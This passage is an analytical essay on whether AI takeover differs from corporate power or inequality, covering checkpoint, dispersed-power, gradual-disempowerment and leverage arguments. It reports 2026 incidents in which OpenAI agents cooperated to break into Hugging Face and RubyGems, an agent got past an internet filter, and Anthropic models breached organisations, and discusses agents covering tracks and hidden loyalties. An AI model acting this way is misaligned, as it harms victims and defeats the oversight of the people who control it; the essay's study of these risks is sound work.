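*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a sharper defence of the more reassuring lesson. It replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. In this version, corporations pursue goals because goal-directed behaviour is valuable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals humanity would want, and one that pursued only revenue could prosper for a while and then use its influence to do blatant harm. Corporations also have abilities far beyond any individual's. A set of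 corporations with bad goals should therefore be able to take control of the future, quickly or gradually.

The argument would also imply that corporations will end humanity, which few people believe, so Grace infers that something is missing from it. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to destroy the world. If so, she says, the argument about AI needs to include those conditions, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations.

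This is a good objection to the argument as people often state it, but it cannot show that AI is safe, because the missing premises may turn out to be true. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. A harsher critic of corporations, such as Runciman, could also question whether two or three centuries is long enough to conclude that humanity can survive them.

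### How advanced AI might differ from a corporation

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky replies to the general comparison with corporations and supplies some of the premises that Grace finds missing. He grants that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, but argues that this works only for tasks that people can divide among themselves. If Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against the rest of the world. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, adds that no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

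Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrates this limit with a simple model in which a company asks many people for an idea and keeps the best one. If ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and people think independently, the best of ten ideas will score about 131 on average, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. In practice, colleagues tend to think alike, which reduces the gain, and the company benefits only if its managers can recognise the best idea. Miles also points out that a company can do a lot of work in a day and still react slowly, because it can't respond faster than the people inside it. This is partly why governments can keep up with companies.

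Yudkowsky's point about motive matters more for a takeover. An executive who breaks the law for her company may go to prison while the shareholders keep the gains. Even tobacco companies employ people who would refuse to help destroy everyone, including themselves. Each company must also deal with rivals, governments and trading partners made up of people as clever and fast as its own. Yudkowsky contrasts such companies with a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that would turn everything within reach into paperclips.

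The table sets out the main differences and how far they rest on evidence.

| Feature | Corporation | Advanced AI, as the replies describe it | Shown or assumed by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | More staff means more output, but no one thinks faster | Thinks and acts before people can react | Shown for many short tasks; assumed for long campaigns against alert opponents |
| Copying | Has to recruit and train each person | Runs as many copies as its computers allow | Shown: about 1,200 agents took part in the July 2026 incident |
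| Unity of purpose | Staff have careers, consciences and rivalries | Copies cooperate perfectly | Mostly assumed: about 700 of those agents joined the attack |
| Best single idea | Limited to what its people can think of and recognise | Finds strategies no human has imagined | Shown in games such as Go; assumed for gaining power |
| Dependence on human staff | Cannot run without people, who may refuse, leak or resign | Needs few people or none | Assumed: people still build and run the computers |
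| Exposure to law | Courts can fine the company and jail its managers | No career or liberty to lose | Shown for the software itself, but courts can still reach its owners |

Copying is the best established of these differences. It also makes unity of purpose more plausible, because copies of one model start with the same training. Some of the July agents ended their own runs to help the others learn, which few employees would do for a colleague. But about 500 agents did not join the attack, so identical training doesn't guarantee that every copy will cooperate.

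Grace doubts that better ideas bring power as reliably as those replying to the sceptics assume. She notes that elephants do not rule gnats and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also matter a lot, and an AI system may start with none of them. Yudkowsky would answer that a sufficiently advanced AI could overcome these disadvantages, for instance by designing its own nanotechnology. He may be right, but this is the least tested of his claims, and his contrast between AI and corporations is strongest where it relies on such abilities.

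Yudkowsky also criticises the two lessons that people draw from the comparison. The first is that AI is no more dangerous than corporations, which he says treats something as harmless because it has a precedent. The second is that corporations are the real danger. He argues that this changes the subject unless one first shows that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. Both criticisms are fair, although someone can campaign against corporate power without first settling the question of superintelligence.

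### When a corporation runs largely on AI

Miles leaves companies that use AI out of his comparison because including them would make it circular. But companies do use AI, and the comparison gets harder to apply as AI does more of their work.

A freight company could have a board of directors, a dozen managers and no other staff, with AI agents setting its prices, negotiating its contracts and choosing its routes. It could react in seconds and expand by renting more computers instead of hiring. Hardly anyone would be left to leak a document or refuse an order. Most of the limits that the table lists for corporations would be gone, yet the law would still treat it as an ordinary company that can own property, sign contracts and lobby ministers. In Grace's scenario where AI systems never gain much power, this is partly because they hold no property and people treat them with suspicion. Agents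 that work through a company can use its property and avoid some of the suspicion.

Having survived corporations so far is less reassuring about AI, because corporations depend on people and AI may not. Shalizi wrote in *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023) that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". Runciman similarly writes that states and corporations have never been able to escape entirely from their human make-up, but warns that thinking machines may change that. If corporations have mostly served people because they needed workers and customers, they could serve people less as that need shrinks, and so could a state that no longer depended on its citizens.

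The possibility of a gradual loss of control also undermines the contrast that Yudkowsky and Miles draw between corporations and AI. Yudkowsky describes an AI that confronts companies and governments from outside. A gradual loss of control would not require a confrontation, because companies could hand over their work to AI one department at a time and go on trading under the same names.

The freight company would still face some human limits, because courts could fine its owners and jail its directors. That would give them a reason to watch the agents, but the threat works only while the directors can follow what the agents are doing and step in. A rival that removed its last human approvals would move faster, and the directors would feel pressure to do the same.

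Farrell and Shalizi give a reason why competition might instead favour companies that keep human staff. Junior staff know things about local conditions that never reach head office, and they quietly adapt bad instructions. Automated systems tend to miss cases that do not fit their patterns, and may give no sign of it. The freight company might send lorries down a road that every local driver knows to avoid in winter, and lose customers to a competitor that still employs people. If that is typical, competition will keep people in companies for a long time. But this protection would last only as long as the agents kept making such mistakes.

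## The argument that dispersed power prevents a takeover

The freight company run by AI agents would still depend on people. It would buy electricity from a utility, use public roads and need a licence that an official could withdraw. Some sceptics think this dependence rules out a takeover, because an AI system would have to defeat or win over many people and institutions, any of which could raise the alarm.

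### Narayanan and Kapoor on power and intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of numerical risk estimates, make the fullest case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

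Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI adds to those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the system to be far ahead only in a few tasks, such as chess, where speed decides the result. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

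Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of takeover into two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is inevitable, so they try to give the systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining much power, using methods that engineers already know. Designers can limit a program's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that halt it automatically when something goes wrong, as such breakers have done in share trading since the "flash crash" of 2010.

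They also expect institutions to have decades to add such safeguards. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and retrained their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its predictions relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

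This slowness matters for a takeover because organisations usually test a system on small decisions before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

A system that behaves well only while the stakes are low would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor address this objection by treating deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the system's internals. They may be right, but this part of their case depends more on future research than on the history of electricity.

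Their evidence that markets reward caution is mixed. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful of four self-driving car companies, leads the field on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But they concede that social media companies neglected safety and did well anyway, because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission from an argument about seizing power, since armies have more power to coerce than any other institution.

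*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a slow start doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because its effects may arrive gradually at first even if it is not.

### What the two have written since 2025

That September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They also argued that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They added that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

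The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the claim about deployment. No customer had adopted the model mainly responsible, and its agents broke in without having to earn anyone's trust in small steps.

The pair had partly anticipated this difficulty two months before the attack, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They pointed out that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the point also applies to an AI system that attacks on its own. To counter such dangers they rely on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They want rewards for people who report software flaws, better screening of synthetic biology orders, and help for hospitals, schools and power grids that cannot defend themselves.

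They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful AI. The main techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay its spread only briefly unless they became very intrusive. But they admit that the American government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. They found no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. Their argument therefore shows that institutions could protect people, but it also gives some reason to doubt that they will.

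In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. His talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), gives a reason to expect companies to keep people in charge for now. Over about two years of model releases, AI agents became much more accurate, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A reliable agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, and knows when it has failed. Unreliability is a good reason not to let an agent run a business alone, but it is less reassuring about break-ins, because an intruder needs to succeed only once, even after many failures.

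By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) were writing about loss of control as something that had already happened. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they look for a middle position between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have mostly seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

### The checkpoints argument

Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, and three colleagues argued in a 2023 essay for Noema that even if someone built a superintelligence, it could not wipe out humanity by itself. One species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment, and they argued that AI would need people's help to do any of these. People supply its energy and chips, would have to give it weapons, and decide how many data centres to build.

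To do without people, an AI system would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, as well as machines to build data centres and lay cables. Richards and his colleagues expect this automation to take a long time, because robotics advances more slowly than software. At each major step, people could notice the danger and stop. Until the last step, a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people, because it would depend on them as people depend on plants for oxygen.

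The comparison with plants is a better argument against extinction than against takeover. People depend on wheat and keep it alive, but they decide where it grows and when to cut it. An AI system that needed miners and electricians could keep them alive and working while making all the important decisions itself.

Swoboda and colleagues set out a formal version of the argument with five checkpoints:

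1. People can decide not to build a superintelligence.
2. They can keep control of the resources it needs.
3. They can decide not to automate the whole economy.
4. They can deny it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The argument concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version relies only on people deciding not to build AI that could cause it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, relied on shutdown in 2016, asking whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

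Swoboda and colleagues reply that every checkpoint after the decision to build a superintelligence would work only against a weaker opponent. A superintelligence would plan and persuade far better than people, so it could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so essential to banks and power grids that shutting it down would hurt everyone.

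This is a strong reply to Schmidt, but it doesn't fully answer Richards. Even a system defined as superintelligent would depend on the people who run chip factories, however cleverly it traded. But it could pay or deceive them. Human rulers have always depended on other people for food and weapons, and many have ruled for decades. Dependence on workers restrains a ruler only if the workers know what they are supporting and can refuse together.

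Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in deciding not to build a dangerous system, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tools for examining its inner workings sometimes give plausible but false explanations. Agreement is also hard to reach, as no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

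Several checkpoints also help less if they can fail for the same reason. If each of the five has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous system and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that one cause, such as a race between companies, disables them all, the chance of complete failure rises to about one in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why the checkpoints' independence matters more than their number.

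### Whether many AI systems would balance one another

Another hope is that powerful AI itself will be dispersed among many companies, states and individuals, so that any system that tries to take over will face others of similar strength. Narayanan and Kapoor defend part of this idea. They want defenders to have AI as good as the attackers', and they cite Google's use of language models to find flaws in open-source software. They also warn against everyone relying on the same model, because one flaw would then expose them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

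They acknowledge that some policies that would help if AI is normal technology, including the open release of models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The checkpoints argument relies on being able to shut a model down, which dispersing AI makes harder, so anyone who wants both protections has to explain who would turn off an open model.

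The systems might also cooperate. OpenAI's July agents did so even though the company had expected them to work independently, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. All of them came from one company, so this is evidence only about copies, but it still suggests a risk for companies that use one copy of a model to supervise another. Systems from different companies might be harder to bring together, although rival states often make deals when each expects to gain more than it would by fighting.

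Competition can weaken human control even if the systems never cooperate, as it might at the freight company. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies under competitive pressure would keep human approval of every AI decision, except as a rubber stamp. They recommend audits and monitoring instead, and expect regulation to stop companies from cutting corners, as it did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Accidents in those industries had identifiable victims and an identifiable culprit. Gradual disempowerment is harder to regulate than an unsafe boiler because, if companies slowly give AI more of their management decisions, there may be no accident to investigate.

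A lasting balance of power among AI systems could also fail to protect people. Russia, Prussia and Austria were each strong enough to stop the others from dominating the region, and between 1772 and 1795 they preserved that balance by dividing Poland among themselves until none of it was left. Rival AI systems could likewise keep one another in check while settling their disputes at humanity's expense. The balance would protect people only if at least some of the strong systems reliably acted on people's behalf, and making them do so is the original problem of alignment.

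### Which checkpoints held in 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test, since companies and governments had several chances to intervene.

*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No leading company had shown this much restraint in 2023, and the pauses show that companies can stop valuable work while competing with rivals. But no court, regulator or rival forced them to stop. The pauses are therefore evidence that the people who own the computers can still intervene, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone else can.

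OpenAI's August pause did not fix the problem. On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models.

The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This case best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a system failed a test and its makers withheld it from customers. But withholding a model protects the public only from dangers that begin with release, and the July attack came from inside the company.

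The European Union has power over AI companies that does not depend on their goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly apply to models that companies sell in Europe, so they may not cover a system that a Californian company uses only internally. European lawmakers also postponed duties for high-risk AI systems that summer, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

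In February, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the clearest sign that dispersal can itself remove a checkpoint, since having capable rivals became a reason not to stop. Anthropic's pauses that summer show that a company may still stop some work without a pledge, but outsiders can no longer hold it to one.

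On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it in a headline that day as a deal to "self-police". The accord has some value because the companies accepted in principle that others should check their work. But the American government, which has more power over these companies than any other institution, left them free to ignore it. Having many institutions with power over AI companies gives little protection if those institutions choose not to use it.

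Every checkpoint also depends on somebody noticing in time. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Other cases took longer to emerge. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, which distributes code used across the software industry. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), the researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called their actions "benign".

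Dispersed power did help here. A victim and independent researchers exposed behaviour that the company had missed or not made public, though only after the damage was done. With fewer outsiders, it might have been discovered later or never. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, warned that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to get better at detecting deception as well as at practising it. In July, OpenAI was slow to notice even though its agents had left tens of thousands of messages behind.

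## Whether AI takeover would differ from existing inequality

Some sceptics conclude that an AI takeover would only continue existing inequality with different rulers. A cleaner who has never had a say in her country's trade policy might not notice at first if machines took charge, because strangers would still be making that policy. Whether the sceptics are right depends on what she could still lose. For example, her employer and her government now need something from her, and after a takeover they might not.

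### When AI's gain would be people's loss

Bales shows that AI systems could gain power without people losing any, because the word "power" covers two things. Power-to is the capacity to do many different things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients become healthier. Power-over is the ability to make other people do what they would not otherwise do. On the standard argument for takeover, AI systems will seek power-to, since money and computing power help with almost any goal. It takes a further argument to show that people would then lose power.

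Power over others can be harmless, as when a good basketball coach tells players how to train, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls power over people "domination" when it is illegitimate. He uses "incapacitation" to mean that people can no longer build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and friends, and "disenfranchisement" to mean that humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

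Inequality already leaves many people dominated and incapacitated. However extreme it becomes, it cannot disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human still shapes a civilisation that follows one dictator's whims. By these definitions, a takeover would differ in kind from inequality. This is a weak answer to the sceptic, though, because the cleaner has little reason to care whether the ruler who ignores her is human. Bales himself remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

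AI systems might disempower people by controlling them, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which the systems are strong enough to overpower people but still have something to gain or fear from them. Force would also have to work better than trade, and he doubts that it always would, because people could retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled. Systems with vast ambitions might instead take the land, energy and materials that people need, even if people were neither useful nor threatening. In his mildest case, AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and leave Earth to humans, who live well but have no say in most of what civilisation does.

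He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants its assumptions about AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

The comparison with inequality depends most on what happens above the Goldilocks zone. An AI system that needs nothing from people has little reason to order them around, but also has one less reason to avoid harming them. The same is true of a human ruler whose machines do all the work.

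### The leverage argument

The main argument that an AI takeover would differ from existing inequality is that AI could end the powerful's reliance on ordinary people. At present, firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and generals need soldiers who obey, so ordinary people can influence the powerful by withholding their labour, taxes or obedience.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) draws on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes, which endangered them personally and stopped their factories. They also had reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because industry needed skilled and healthy workers. In his view, AI and humanoid robots could remove both motives.

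As a simplified example, suppose a ruler will concede no more than he expects to lose from a general strike. His expected loss is the chance of a strike multiplied by the share of his revenue that depends on workers.

| Share of revenue that depends on workers | Largest concession if the chance of a strike is 30% | Largest concession if a strike is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% of revenue | 60% of revenue |
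| 30% | 9% of revenue | 30% of revenue |
| 5% | 1.5% of revenue | 5% of revenue |

When the share of revenue that a strike threatens falls from 60 to 5 per cent, the ruler's largest concession falls from 18 to 1.5 per cent of revenue. Better organisation cannot make up for this, because even a strike that is certain threatens only 5 per cent of his revenue.

People with little leverage could still live comfortably. If automation made the ruler's revenue twelve times as large, 1.5 per cent of the new revenue would be worth as much as 18 per cent of the old. People would then be no poorer, but they could do much less to stop the ruler if he later decided to cut their share.

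The example leaves out elections, riots, conscience and rival leaders who want popular support. It also assumes that people whose work is needed can refuse to do it. Slave owners depended heavily on slaves, who got very little in return because their owners could punish refusal with violence. People's work therefore gives them leverage only if somebody needs it and they can stop doing it.

### How leverage could disappear by degrees

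In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their leverage without anyone planning it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. The second reason may matter more, but it is hard to notice because nobody has seen the systems run any other way.

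People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. American workers have received about 60 per cent of the country's GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. Workers then lose their wages and spend less. This can begin before AI is able to do the work, because a student who expects a job to disappear won't train for it. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from other economists' work, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look reassuring.

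In the milder outcome they describe, people stay well off through shares or government payments, but AI systems make most economic decisions and a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to people. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities, although the economy is booming.

Culture also depends on people in a less obvious way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails, which limits the damage it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early example, "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models.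 Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. This shows that some patterns spread partly because machines reproduce them easily. But people did most of the spreading, so the example is weak evidence that a culture could sustain itself without them.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police, and officials who interpret the law. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove that restraint, and AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew.

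The effect on taxes is easier to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε reflects how strongly taxable income from work shrinks as tax rises. With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the maximum is about 46 per cent of GDP if capital receives 40 per cent of income, and about 5 per cent if capital receives 95 per cent.

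A government that taxes workers has a financial reason to keep them educated, healthy and cooperative. It could replace lost revenue from workers by taxing AI companies, but it would then have a financial reason to look after those companies instead.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would keep one another in check. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people. If the state responds by taxing the companies and paying everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

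The paper makes an argument about incentives but does not estimate how likely any of this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it, along with Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The assumption matters because, if automation stalled when workers still brought in 30 per cent of the ruler's revenue in the toy example, his largest concession would fall from 18 to 9 per cent. Workers with half their former leverage would probably face more inequality, but that would not amount to a takeover.

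### Elites who no longer need anyone

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could leave every human worse off. Carvalho is more concerned with a small elite that benefits. He imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family has to hire workers, sell cars and pay taxes to afford its way of life. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow food on the family's land. It would then have no workers to pay and no sales for the government to tax. Feudal lords never had this option, because they needed peasants to feed them and stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates.

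He thinks that in the worst case such families would see no reason to fund schools, pensions or a universal basic income, and might leave everyone else to die. He calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome that deserves preparation.

Carvalho implausibly assumes that elites would all behave alike. If feeding everyone cost a thousandth of what an automated economy produced, a few generous owners could pay for it. He expects the rich to lose their sympathy for other people once they stop living and working among them, but some rich people already give money to strangers on other continents. The better objection to relying on generosity is that the givers, or their heirs, could stop at any time, and the recipients could not make them continue.

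A small group might also use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Coups have always required many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

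Davidson and his co-authors see several ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government then trusted with its army, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they helped design. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack opponents or develop weapons. The report recommends that AI systems follow the law instead of any individual, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems.

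A coup of this kind requires obedient AI, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have been obedient enough. Of the takeover cases, this one most resembles ordinary tyranny because human rulers would remain in charge, but unlike past tyrants, they could stay in power without anyone else's cooperation.

### Evidence from states that live on oil

No country has yet automated most of its economy. The nearest historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments get much of their money from oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens.

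In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and how democratic they already were. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, which weakens demands for a say in government. They can afford larger security forces. And their countries grow rich without the changes in education and work that often accompany democracy.

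Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may rely on oil because earlier misfortunes or bad governments kept other industries from developing, and those same causes may have kept it authoritarian. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark would then tell us little about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in data going back as far as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such decline, and in some tests resource reliance was associated with more democracy.

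Three years later, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that foreign companies had taken most of the profits from oil in many countries until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s, so an effect that works through government revenue should appear only after that. Looking at the later period separately, they found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. Nationalisation gave them a good reason to divide the data there, though dividing data after a disappointing result warrants caution.

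The evidence suggests that oil money helps autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that new revenue destroys an established democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it began producing oil in the 1970s, and it remains one.

The government of an automated economy, like that of an oil state, could fund itself from the profits of a few enterprises that employ few people. But Norway also taxes its workers heavily, and oil states still need people as police, soldiers and clerks. A government that had automated those jobs too would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does, so the historical evidence from oil states may understate the danger.

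Another difference points the other way. Governments generally own the oil in their territory, but private companies own most advanced AI, and many countries would have to buy it from abroad. Carvalho expects such countries to struggle to tax American AI companies, which could shift profits to tax havens. Their governments might gain no independence and come to depend on foreign companies instead of their own workers.

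The Gulf monarchies also complicate the leverage argument. Many of their citizens live comfortably without paying income tax, which suggests that rulers may keep providing for people whose taxes they don't need. Migrants do much of the work in these countries, but this has not given them much power. They have far less say than citizens, partly because an employer or official can send them home.

### The case that takeover would be more of the same

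The simplest objection is that a takeover would continue a process already under way. Carvalho reports that workers' share of American income has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression, whereas Kulveit and colleagues call labour's share "remarkably stable". Both descriptions can be roughly right if the recent fall is small beside the one that full automation would cause, but they show how hard it is to tell whether the process has begun.

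A steady process can still lead to a new situation. If a port replaces half its dock workers with machines, the rest can delay the ships by walking out. The round of redundancies that replaces the last workers looks like the earlier ones, but it ends the workers' power to stop the port because nobody is left to walk out.

Another objection is that it doesn't matter which danger we have in mind, because the remedies are the same. Redistribution, antitrust law and stronger democracy would all help against inequality, and Carvalho recommends forms of antitrust and democratic reform against AI oligarchy. He wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any person or company controls, and some members of parliament to be ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

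These measures would help, but some of them would reduce inequality without restoring control. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. If the rate were 10 per cent and a company charged a customer a dollar, ten cents would go to the government of the country where the customer used the model. The tax would give poorer countries a share of the proceeds, but it would also make their governments more like those of oil states, whose revenue does not depend on their citizens' work. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such laws early, before they lose the incentive to look after their people.

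*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which several governments tax heavily and redistribute wealth. People's lives improve at first, and they don't revolt. By the time they realise they have lost control, they depend so heavily on the machines that switching them off would immediately wreck the economy. The scenario is a coherent story rather than evidence, but it shows how a society could largely solve poverty and still lose control.

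Antitrust law could increase the risk of AI takeover. Breaking up a large AI company reduces its owner's power, but the smaller companies may compete harder and hand decisions to machines sooner. Someone who cares only about inequality can ignore this side effect.

A third reply, and the most serious objection to the leverage argument, is that people would still have the vote, which can protect those who have no work to withhold. American pensioners cannot go on strike, yet poverty among them fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole improvement to Social Security. He thinks the system is financially unsustainable but that no politician could politically survive abolishing it. Gilens and Page found that average citizens have little independent influence, but the public as a whole still seems to affect what governments do.

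*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which people keep the vote but it loses its value. Robots join the workforce as legal persons from 2030, and humans become a minority of the electorate, with little power even as a bloc. Lawmakers could prevent this by refusing to give robots the vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that is harder to prevent, in which elected politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, write the laws and explain what they mean.

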